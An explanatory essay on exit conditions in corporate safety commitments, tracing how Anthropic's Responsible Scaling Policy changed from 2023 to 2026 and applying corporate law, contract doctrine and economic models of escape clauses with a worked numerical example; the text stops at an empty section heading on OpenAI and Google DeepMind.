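# Exit conditions for safety-oriented companies: when a mission-driven vendor may abandon its commitments

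## What an exit condition is and where a company's promises are written

An exit condition is a stated circumstance or procedure under which a company may lawfully or openly stop keeping a commitment. Companies that promise to put safety, or some other public mission, ahead of profit nearly always have one. It may be a clause about competitors or a stockholder vote, but often it is just the board's power to rewrite its own policy. Much of the promise's value depends on how easily the company can use the exit condition and who can stop it.

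Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, left a promise this way in February 2026. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its systems, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, it called this perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) replaced the commitment with goals it described as nonbinding. It explained that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Nine months later it still paused the release of its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*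 (Nolan, 2026) reported a delay of at least six weeks, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend it in January. Anthropic was no longer obliged to pause, but it had written in an April 2026 note on the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it remained "free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it saw fit.

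### The six elements

A complete exit condition has six elements: a trigger, someone who decides that the trigger has occurred, a standard of evidence, a procedure, a replacement for the old commitment, and a duty to tell someone. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a short exit condition for emergencies. It refers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect part of its board.

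| Element | What it settles | Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event opens the exit | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, where AI would help the defense |
| Decider | Who determines that the event has occurred | Nobody by name; changes to the policy in general need the board's approval after it consults the trust |
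| Evidence | How much proof the decider needs | A "compelling case" |
| Procedure | Which steps come first | Consultation with governmental authorities |
| Replacement | What the company still owes afterwards | A "substantial loosening" of the restrictions, with no minimum |
| Notice | Who must hear of it | The public, "to the extent possible" |

The trigger is narrow, and a rival's ordinary product launch would not come close to meeting it. The other elements are much looser. Consultation does not require consent, so Anthropic could hear a government's objection and go ahead anyway. The replacement is the least specified element. It does not list which safeguards survive the emergency or set a date for the old rules to return. A company with a clause like this could go from a full promise to almost none in one step.

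A well-drafted trigger can also fail because of who decides whether it has been met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, commits the company to delay a highly capable model as needed while it has a clear lead over competitors, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It is harder for an outsider to check what Anthropic's managers believe about their lead than to check whether a rival has released a model, and waiting is expensive for those managers.

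### Boards, shares and duties

Stockholders own a corporation and ordinarily elect its board of directors, which runs it. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the people who carry them out. Whoever can elect a majority of the board therefore indirectly decides whether the company keeps its commitments.

A share of stock gives its holder a vote and a claim on money (dividends, and part of the price if someone buys the company). Companies can separate the two by issuing several classes of shares on different terms, which they set out in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. Suppose a company issues 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with 20 votes each, all with the same claim on profits. The founders own a tenth of the company but cast 200 of its 290 votes, about 69%.

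Real arrangements can be more elaborate. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing provided for five classes of common stock, with only one for sale. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class, Class T, whose purpose is control. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, described Class T's financial claim as very small. Class T holders could at first elect one of five directors, and later three.

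Directors of an ordinary American company owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to look after their interests with care and loyalty. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the traditional rule as a duty to "maximize stockholder value". A director who wants to give up revenue for safety must therefore be ready to argue that stockholders will gain in the long run.

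A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, and Morley and colleagues reported that the benefit named in its certificate is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

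The public cannot enforce that balance. Under § 365 of the code, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so a charity with the same mission, or a town affected by the company's decisions, cannot sue over how the board struck the balance. Only stockholders can sue, and § 367 requires that they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $500 billion, listing therefore lowers the threshold from $10 billion of stock to $2 million.

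Even if stockholders clear that bar, the directors face a lenient test. They have done their duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The board must report on its progress to stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless the certificate or bylaws require it. *AI Governance*, by the investment fund Variant, found no court that had held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first PBC statute. PBC status is best understood as permission to keep an expensive promise, because it protects the board from stockholders who would rather have the money. It puts little pressure on a board that has decided to stop keeping the promise, and stockholders can vote the status away.

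### Where a company can write a promise

A public statement is the easiest promise to abandon. Amodei (2026) wrote in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". Whoever makes such a statement can take it back in the next essay, and hardly anyone can sue. Investors may have a claim if a false statement misled them into buying shares, but a statement of honest intention is seldom false just because the intention later changes.

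A company policy at least has a procedure for changing it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to Anthropic's RSP. The board approves them in consultation with the trust, which has no veto, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Outsiders ordinarily have no right to sue over a policy of this kind, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework" on its website. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require AI developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Anthropic addresses those requirements in separate documents, so it can rewrite the voluntary policy without necessarily changing its obligations to regulators.

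People may still believe a policy promises more than its text supports. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times. Such assurances can persuade someone to take a job or drop a criticism, but they rarely give that person a legal claim.

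A company can change a contract only if the other party agrees. That party might be a customer, or the seller in a merger who wants the buyer to preserve a mission. The parties can sue to enforce the contract, and so can a third party if the contract gives it that right, but the public cannot. A board is also in breach if it ignores a binding side letter, a short agreement that often accompanies an investment, that another party has signed. Variant therefore cannot be right to count such letters among the documents a board can change by itself. Courts usually award money for a breach and only sometimes order the company to perform, so a company can often abandon a contractual commitment by paying damages.

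Contracts also have to leave some decisions to the board, however well they are drafted. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita pointed out that an agreement could forbid particular transactions, such as selling a lab's assets to a for-profit firm, but that nobody can write down in advance which chief executive to hire or how to balance business against social needs in every situation.

The certificate of incorporation is harder to change, because the directors need a stockholder vote to amend it. If an amendment would harm the rights of one class of shares, that class generally votes on it separately, which is why Variant advises founders to attach any veto over the mission to its own class. Stockholders can sue if the company violates its certificate, though in a PBC, claims about balancing are subject to the ownership threshold. The usual problem is that the wording is too broad. A commitment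 to advancing human well-being, for example, is difficult to amend, but it is nearly impossible to show that a company has violated it.

A trust deed adds a second set of people, the trustees, who hold property (here, voting shares) and must use it as the deed directs. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can complain to a court, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which has a goal and no beneficiaries. As Morley and colleagues described it, the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. These parties may also profit if the trustees give way. Amendments ordinarily need the consent of the trustees and of either the stockholders or, until the trustees can elect a majority of the board, the directors. However, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees, so how hard the deed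 is to change depends more on the size of that supermajority than on the formality of the document.

Commitments are hardest to abandon under nonprofit law. A nonprofit has no owners who could vote to drop its mission. Its board can amend its documents, but the assets remain committed to charitable purposes, and redirecting them usually requires satisfying a state attorney general or a court. Typically only the attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, and Tallarita considers attorney general offices too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits.

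This ranking measures how hard the words are to change. A ranking by how willing people are to enforce them would be different. A customer with money at stake has a better reason to sue than an overworked public official, even though the contract is the easier document to change. A company can also split its promises among several documents. Anthropic wrote its broad purpose into its certificate and gave its trustees shares that let them elect directors, but it put the promise to pause in a policy. Under that policy's rules, removing the promise took the board's approval and a consultation with the trust.

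### Four ways of leaving

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can use the exit condition written into it, amend it, break it, or reinterpret it so that it no longer applies.

A company that uses a written exit keeps its word, and everyone who read the clause had fair warning. But the company has to argue that the trigger has occurred, and it has a stake in the outcome. Williams and Freund examined this problem for the research organization GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The second version of the RSP had a wider exit than the first. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was reaching the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argued that relying on this exit would have given Anthropic an incentive to describe the extra risk from its own models as small even when it was not.

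Williams and Freund preferred amendment, the route Anthropic took, in which a company openly changes a rule through the rule's own procedure and explains why. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but agreed that officially withdrawing a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and especially more than quietly editing the policy just before a release. Much of this argument depends on timing. By its own account, Anthropic acted before its models reached the levels at which it expected to be unable to comply. If it had waited until a model reached those levels, the amendment would have been hard to distinguish from a breach. Williams and Freund acknowledged that even a timely amendment has a drawback, because the old commitment had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards.

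A breach occurs when a company acts against a rule that is still in force. The consequences depend on where the company wrote the promise. Breaking a contract can lead to damages, while breaking a policy may bring only embarrassment, if anyone finds out. A company may also amend a rule soon after breaching it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. The new version of the policy, published at the same time, lengthened the interval to six months.

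A company can change what a commitment means by reinterpreting it, without changing the text. Someone has to apply any rule to facts its drafters did not foresee, and Anthropic's policy assigns the Responsible Scaling Officer to make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The danger is greater when the trigger is vague and meeting it would be expensive. In February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, and nothing in the episode suggests bad faith, but a company interpreting its own rule for convenience could have issued much the same determination. Tallarita found a plainer case in the early commitment of OpenAI,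 another AI developer, to work for the public benefit "when applicable". The board decides when the commitment applies, and it can change its mind without a vote or a new text that outsiders could compare with the old one.

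## Why a promise may need a way out, and what the way out should cost

A company that has promised to serve the public "when applicable" can stop whenever it likes, without penalty. A promise with no exit would prevent this, but several economists and political scientists came to prefer a promise that its maker can leave by accepting a penalty. Their fields have debated the question for decades, mostly in connection with exchange rates and tariffs.

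### Why promises need binding

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so a flat refusal to pay more is unconvincing. The buyer can gain by giving up the choice to pay more. He makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He really would walk away, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

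Promises also depend on giving up a choice. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. The right is valuable because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court. A company that exposes itself to a penalty can obtain loans, contracts or trust that it could not get with words alone.

Even an honest and far-sighted promiser needs something of this kind, for a reason Kydland and Prescott (1977) give in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose a government does not want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build levees there. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government builds the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it freely, but inventors who expected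 that would invent less. In both cases the best plan at the start stops being the best plan later, because other people have already acted on it. The background paper for the two economists' Nobel Prize (2004) calls this the time-consistency problem.

A safety promise can fail in the same way. A company promises to hold back dangerous products, and because of that promise researchers join it and officials leave it alone. By the time a product is ready, the company already has those benefits, and only the sacrifice of keeping the promise remains. Its managers need not have lied. Kydland and Prescott argued that even policymakers who are not "stupid or evil" should follow rules, because the trouble comes from choosing whatever is best at the time. They recommended simple rules, so that everyone notices a departure, and procedures that make the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations".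 Even this classic argument for rules therefore allowed an exit, though they did not specify who would declare the emergency.

### Exits that cost something

Economists' main example comes from central banking. A government wants workers and employers to expect stable prices, but once they have set wages, it can raise employment for a while by letting inflation make labor cheaper. Wage-setters expect this and set wages higher, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. One strict solution is to give control of monetary policy to a central banker who especially dislikes inflation and whom nobody can overrule, but that banker will do too little in a deep recession.

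In 1992 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in which the government may overrule the banker, but only at a fixed cost. She showed that a cost between zero and infinity works better than either extreme. Lohmann (2003) later explained in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the government need never incur this cost. Overruling the banker would be worth it only in a severe crisis, and then the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled. Much the same could happen in a company whose stockholders can overrule its trustees. The trustees might give way under pressure without any recorded override, so counting overrides would underestimate how often they had departed from the promise.

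In Lohmann's account, an audience of voters, wage-setters or investors punishes a government that goes back on its commitment. Audiences differ in how well they can tell a good excuse from a bad one. French voters could throw out a government that devalued the franc, but few would have listened to the economic justification. The specialists who followed Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, understood why it missed its monetary targets, and it missed them regularly without harming its reputation. The ideal audience is both well informed and able to punish, but Lohmann thought it was seldom available. People who study AI safety policies are closer to the specialists who followed the Bundesbank. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Williams and Freund could assess its reasons in detail but could impose no penalty beyond criticism.

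Trade treaties set the penalty for exit more explicitly. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modeled two governments that both gain from low tariffs but face unpredictable pressure from their own industries. Without an escape clause, each government can either cooperate or cheat, and cheating ends the cooperation for good. An escape clause also lets a government raise tariffs for one period, pay a set penalty and then resume cooperating. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the treaty achieves little. If it is so high that a government would sooner quit than pay, the first severe shock ends the treaty. With a penalty between these extremes, governments cooperate when the pressure is mild and pay when it is strong. Nobody has to measure the pressure, because a government shows that it intends to return by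 visibly paying the penalty. The treaty organization only has to check that it has paid.

Governments' conduct under the GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, fits this account fairly well. A country that used the treaty's escape clause had to meet a high standard of proof and either compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner counted 150 uses of the clause between 1950 and 1994, compared with more than 2,000 uses since 1970 of the less demanding antidumping rules. Governments also avoided the clause by pressing foreign exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Negotiators eventually banned that practice and suspended the right to retaliate for the first three years of an escape. The comparison is imperfect because antidumping cases rest on a different complaint, that foreign goods are unfairly cheap. Still, it suggests that a company whose written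 exit is very demanding might leave by an easier route, such as reinterpreting the promise.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has promised to withhold a product until it is safe. Keeping the promise will cost the company K, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. The company learns K only after it has promised. Breaking the promise harms the public by 60. The total loss is K if the company keeps the promise and 60 if it does not.

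With no penalty, the company saves K by breaking the promise and loses nothing, so it always breaks it. The expected total loss is 60. An absolute promise, which the company cannot escape, prevents the harm and costs the company 50 on average. This lowers the expected loss but is wasteful in some cases. For example, when K is 95, the company gives up 95 to spare the public 60.

Now suppose the company may abandon the promise if it pays 60 to the people this harms. It keeps the promise whenever K is below 60. That happens 60% of the time, at an average cost of 30, and adds 0.6 × 30 = 18 to the expected loss. In the other 40% of cases it pays and leaves, and the harm of 60 adds 0.4 × 60 = 24, for a total of 42. The fee does not add to the total because the public gains what the company loses. No arrangement can do better, since the smaller of the two losses occurs every time. Neither side has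 reason to prefer the absolute promise, because the fee fully compensates the public and the company's expected cost falls from 50 to 42.

Finally, a condition could replace the fee. The company may leave without paying when K is above 60, and it decides whether K is that high. If outsiders could see K, this would work as well as the fee, although the public would bear its expected loss of 24 without compensation. If only the company can see K, it will invoke the clause every time, because a false claim saves it K and costs it nothing. The expected loss then returns to 60, as if the company had made no promise.

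| Arrangement | When the company breaks the promise | Expected cost of keeping it | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Always | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Absolute promise | Never | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Exit fee of 60, paid to the public | When K exceeds 60 | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Free exit above 60, outsiders can see K | When K exceeds 60 | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Free exit above 60, only the company sees K | Always | 0 | 60 | 60 |

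A conditional exit needs either proof that the trigger has occurred or a price that makes a false claim unprofitable. Checking only some claims can work if the penalty is larger. If an auditor checks one claim in four, a penalty of 240 for a false claim averages 60, which is enough to deter a company that would gain less than 60 by lying. Hidden costs are also a standard concern in trade. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, analyzed escape clauses on the assumption that governments have private information about the political pressure they face.

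The fee removes the need to know K, but someone still has to be able to tell whether the company kept its promise. Schelling gave the example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Nobody can measure that, so the parties have to base the bargain on something they can observe, even if only a rough substitute for what they want.

The fee does not have to be exactly right. For any fee F between 0 and 100, the expected loss is 42 + (F − 60)²/200. A fee of 40 or 80 raises the loss only from 42 to 44, and any fee above 20 and below 100 has a lower expected loss than the absolute promise.

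Where the money goes matters more. If the penalty destroys 60 instead of transferring it, the 40% of cases in which the company leaves add an average of 24 to the total cost, which rises to 66 and is worse than with no promise at all. Obstfeld (1991) made the same point about governments that devalue their currencies in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*. The penalty has to hurt the person who decides without hurting everyone else, as would a pay cut that goes into the government's budget. Damage to a company's reputation is partly a transfer and partly a loss. Customers who move to a rival take their money with them, but if a research team breaks up in protest, some of its work may be lost to everyone.

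### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that everyone agrees on the figure of 60. There is no agreed figure for a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, and a fee that is far too low does much more damage than one that is too high. If the fee stays at 60 while the true harm is H, the expected loss is 18 + 0.4H. This equals the absolute promise's expected loss of 50 when H is 80, and rises to 2,418 when H is 6,000. Once H exceeds 100, the largest loss that keeping the promise can cause, leaving is never worthwhile and the absolute promise is the best rule. Rosendorff and Milner observed that arms-control treaties, such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, lacked clauses for temporary escape, although some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They attributed this to calmer domestic politics. Another reason may be that a temporary lapse in arms control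 can do damage that no later payment would repair.

A company cannot pay a fee larger than its assets. Schelling mentioned that a contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to strike a bargain at all. If the company in the example can pay only 30, it will leave whenever K is above 30, and the expected loss rises from 42 to 46.5. This difference grows with the harm. A company close to bankruptcy is also likely to need the revenue most.

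The people harmed are often not parties to the bargain. Suppose the company owes the fee of 60 to an investor instead of the public, and K turns out to be 30. The company would rather keep its promise than pay 60, so the investor would get nothing. Both do better if the investor accepts 15 to waive the fee. The company then saves 15, the investor earns 15, and the public loses 60. They can make such a deal at any positive K, so the company always leaves and the expected loss is 60 again.

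Schelling saw this weakness in his example of the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the other bettor to call it off. He thought an institution might resist such offers if its business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating. The stockholders who can enforce Anthropic's trust don't have a business that depends on such a reputation.

If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous product, a company that holds back may prevent only 10 of the 60 in harm, and it ought to leave whenever K exceeds 10. But its departure might persuade the competitor to go ahead, and then the harm is more than 60. A single fee cannot fit both situations. Schelling analyzed a game in which two players do better if both hold back, yet each gains by cheating. He concluded that if they have to move at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises. One company's promise doesn't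 bind the other, so some companies write exits that depend on what competitors do.

### Pressure on a visible exit

An exit can weaken a promise before anyone uses it. Schelling warned that a threat loses credibility if the other side can see a loophole in it. If the terms leave room for judgment, he added, both sides will want to find an excuse when the time comes to carry it out. The same could happen with a safety promise, because the company, its investors and its customers may all want to interpret it loosely once a product is ready to sell.

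Obstfeld showed that expectations alone can make a carefully set exit penalty fail. He modeled a government that fixes its exchange rate but may devalue if it accepts a personal political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raise unemployment and make devaluing worth the penalty. If they expect the rate to hold, wages stay moderate and the rate usually holds. In one of his numerical cases, under the same penalty, the government devalues in 13.5% of periods when people expect restraint and in about 45% when they do not. On his scale of losses, a permanently fixed rate scores 2.16. The flexible rule scores 1.90 if things go well and 2.65 if they go badly, so it can improve the outcome by only about half as much as it can worsen it. Obstfeld concluded that an irrevocable rule might be best if the risk of the bad result is substantial. In a milder case, where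 the government had less to gain from surprise inflation and was less willing to accommodate wage demands, the exit worked as intended.

A company's investors can have the same effect as Obstfeld's workers. Suppose they expect the company to leave its promise, so they finance data centers that will pay off only if the product ships. Keeping the promise now costs 50 more, so K runs from 50 to 150. With the fee still at 60, the company leaves 90% of the time and the expected loss is 59.5. If investors had believed the promise was absolute, they would not have financed the data centers, and the loss would have stayed at 50.

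Investors may not believe an absolute promise, however. They then apply the same pressure, and when the company gives way it has no rule to follow. Lohmann contrasted the gold standard, a simple and credible commitment whose breakdown was extremely costly, with Germany's central banking system, which went through major reforms in 1957 and 1992 without disrupting the economy. She borrowed the engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. Rosendorff and Milner pointed to Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, whose members tolerated fewer and fewer currency adjustments as monetary union approached, until Britain and Italy left in 1992. German reunification also put the mechanism under unusual strain, so rigidity was probably only part of the cause.

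The worked example gives a similar result if the company draws a new K every year. With the fee, the expected loss is 42 a year, and a company that pays to leave one year is bound again the next. If the promise is instead absolute, but the company will in fact abandon it for good the first time K exceeds 90, the expected loss is 46.5 a year while the promise lasts and 60 a year after it collapses. The chance that it collapses within ten years is about 65%.

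What people would lose by breaking a promise also affects which promises they make. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identified what policymakers would lose by reneging as a key reason they avoid strong commitments. Rosendorff and Milner likewise argued that many governments could not have signed trade agreements without an escape clause. A company that has to choose between an absolute promise and none may well choose none.

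An absolute promise is the better choice when the harm it is meant to prevent would exceed anything the company could lose by keeping it, and when the company cannot get out of it. Some of the harms AI developers warn about probably meet the first condition, but a policy that a board can rewrite does not meet the second, however strict its wording. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause without owing anyone a payment.

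## Commercial impossibility and clauses about competitors

If Anthropic had made its promise to pause in a contract, it would have needed a court to agree that events had excused it from pausing, and courts seldom agree to that.

### When the law excuses a promise

American law calls this excuse impracticability. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, excuses a seller's failure to deliver if an event has made delivery impracticable and the contract rested on the "basic assumption" that the event would not happen. Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of judge-made law, applies much the same test to contracts of every kind. The party asking to be excused must also be free of fault and must not have accepted the risk.

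According to the Code's official comment, "increased cost alone does not excuse performance" unless an unforeseen event has changed the essential nature of the job. A collapse in the market is no excuse either, because people sign fixed-price contracts to settle who bears that risk.

A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in 1966 in *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States*. A shipping company had agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for about $306,000. Egypt then closed the Suez Canal during a war, and the ship had to sail around Africa, which cost nearly $44,000 more. The court asked whether something unexpected had happened, whether the contract or custom had assigned the risk to either side, and whether the event had made the voyage commercially impracticable. It ruled against the company because the ship and crew were fit for the longer route and an extra cost of about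 14% did not make the voyage impracticable.

Even if a seller is excused, it must share any goods it can still make fairly among its customers and tell those customers what to expect. A temporary obstacle ordinarily only suspends the seller's duty to perform.

Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise would probably fail this test. The company had foreseen the competition. In a footnote to the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which comes close to accepting the cost in advance. The event it feared was that one developer would pause while others pressed on without strong safeguards, and Anthropic conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy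 Version 3.0* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone would be pointless, even if it could afford to. Contract law covers that situation under a separate doctrine, frustration of purpose, which courts apply just as sparingly. But no court had to consider either doctrine, because the promise was in a policy rather than a contract. The company decided for itself that the promise no longer made sense and ended the duty, whereas a judge might only have suspended it.

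### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Level 3, for example, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power grew fourfold. Training had to stop if a test showed that the model was nearing the next level and the safeguards were not ready. The only exception that mentioned other developers was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

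The nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped Anthropic design the policy, and in the same month it suggested that developers adopt a wider exception. A developer could continue if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

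In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a milder form of this idea in a footnote to version 2.0. Under the footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards if another developer without equivalent measures passed a danger threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

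The new trigger was much easier to meet than the old one, because any developer could set it off, even one that had not yet released anything. Anthropic did not say what evidence it would need about a rival's plans, how far it could lower its safeguards, or when it would have to raise them again. The footnote was attached to the paragraph on amending the policy, so using the exception may have required the board's approval, but the text left that unclear. The promised public admission, however, would have embarrassed a company that sells itself on safety.

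Anthropic adjusted its rules again in 2025, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) stopped requiring Level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risk. Eight days after the change took effect, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 safeguards. The reasoning may have been sound, but the timing was bad for confidence in the rule. Version 2.2 still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

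| Version | In force from | Main change to the duty to pause or to its oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New exception for rivals that lack equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for each level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
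| 3.0 | February 2026 | General promise to pause removed, and remaining duties to delay made dependent on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | New definition of the models those duties cover, and a note that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
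| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower definition of the models covered by the duties to delay |

Version 3.0 split the old commitments into two groups. Anthropic still promises some measures whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing Level 3 protections. The more demanding measures, including security that could resist most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Williams and Freund pointed out that this reversed the default. Under version 2, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and has to raise them only if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

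### Who judges a "significant lead"

The two remaining duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors and apply only to models that Anthropic classes as "highly capable". If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A third commitment, to copy a rival's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, does not require a delay.

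| What Anthropic can establish | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at or near that level has strong safeguards | Yes, until it matches them |
| At least one competitor at or near that level lacks them | No |
| It cannot tell | No |

The situation in the last row could be the most common. Anthropic expected that "in many cases" it would lack the information to tell which scenario applied and would have to use its judgment. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so clear evidence that no rival is close will be rare. The second duty is also demanding because it depends on every competitor. If each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

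Starting a delay also requires stronger evidence than ending one. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before the first duty applies, but the duty ends when the company no longer believes that the lead is significant. A rumor about a rival's training run might therefore be enough to end a delay. The policy does not define "significant" in months or any other unit.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make these decisions when they approve a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models. A stricter procedure applies if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already create much of the risk. Anthropic then has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to obtain regulation, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.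 This gives the trustees a veto they did not clearly have over the old exception. The veto is weakened because the executives are the first to judge how heavily the case relies on that argument, and because the board only has to consult the trust before amending the approval rule.

Version 3.2 strengthened the trustees' position by letting them request an outside review of a risk report. A reviewer with access to the unredacted text could check whether Anthropic's comparison with its rivals was reasonable. The reviewer would know no more than Anthropic about its rivals' secrets, but would have less reason to assume the worst about those rivals.

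Anthropic has also changed which models count as highly capable. In February 2026, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed the test to whether the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI's contribution to research had doubled the rate of progress the company would expect without it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

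Suppose AI used to improve by 10 units a year, and other obstacles would now slow it to 5, but AI researchers keep it at 10. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without them, which meets that part of the April test. But it is no faster than before, so it fails the July test, which would require 20. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is weak evidence of that. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but the duty to delay may begin later as a result.

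Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected little from the appendix. He regarded it as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thought solving the coordination problem would take another mechanism.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

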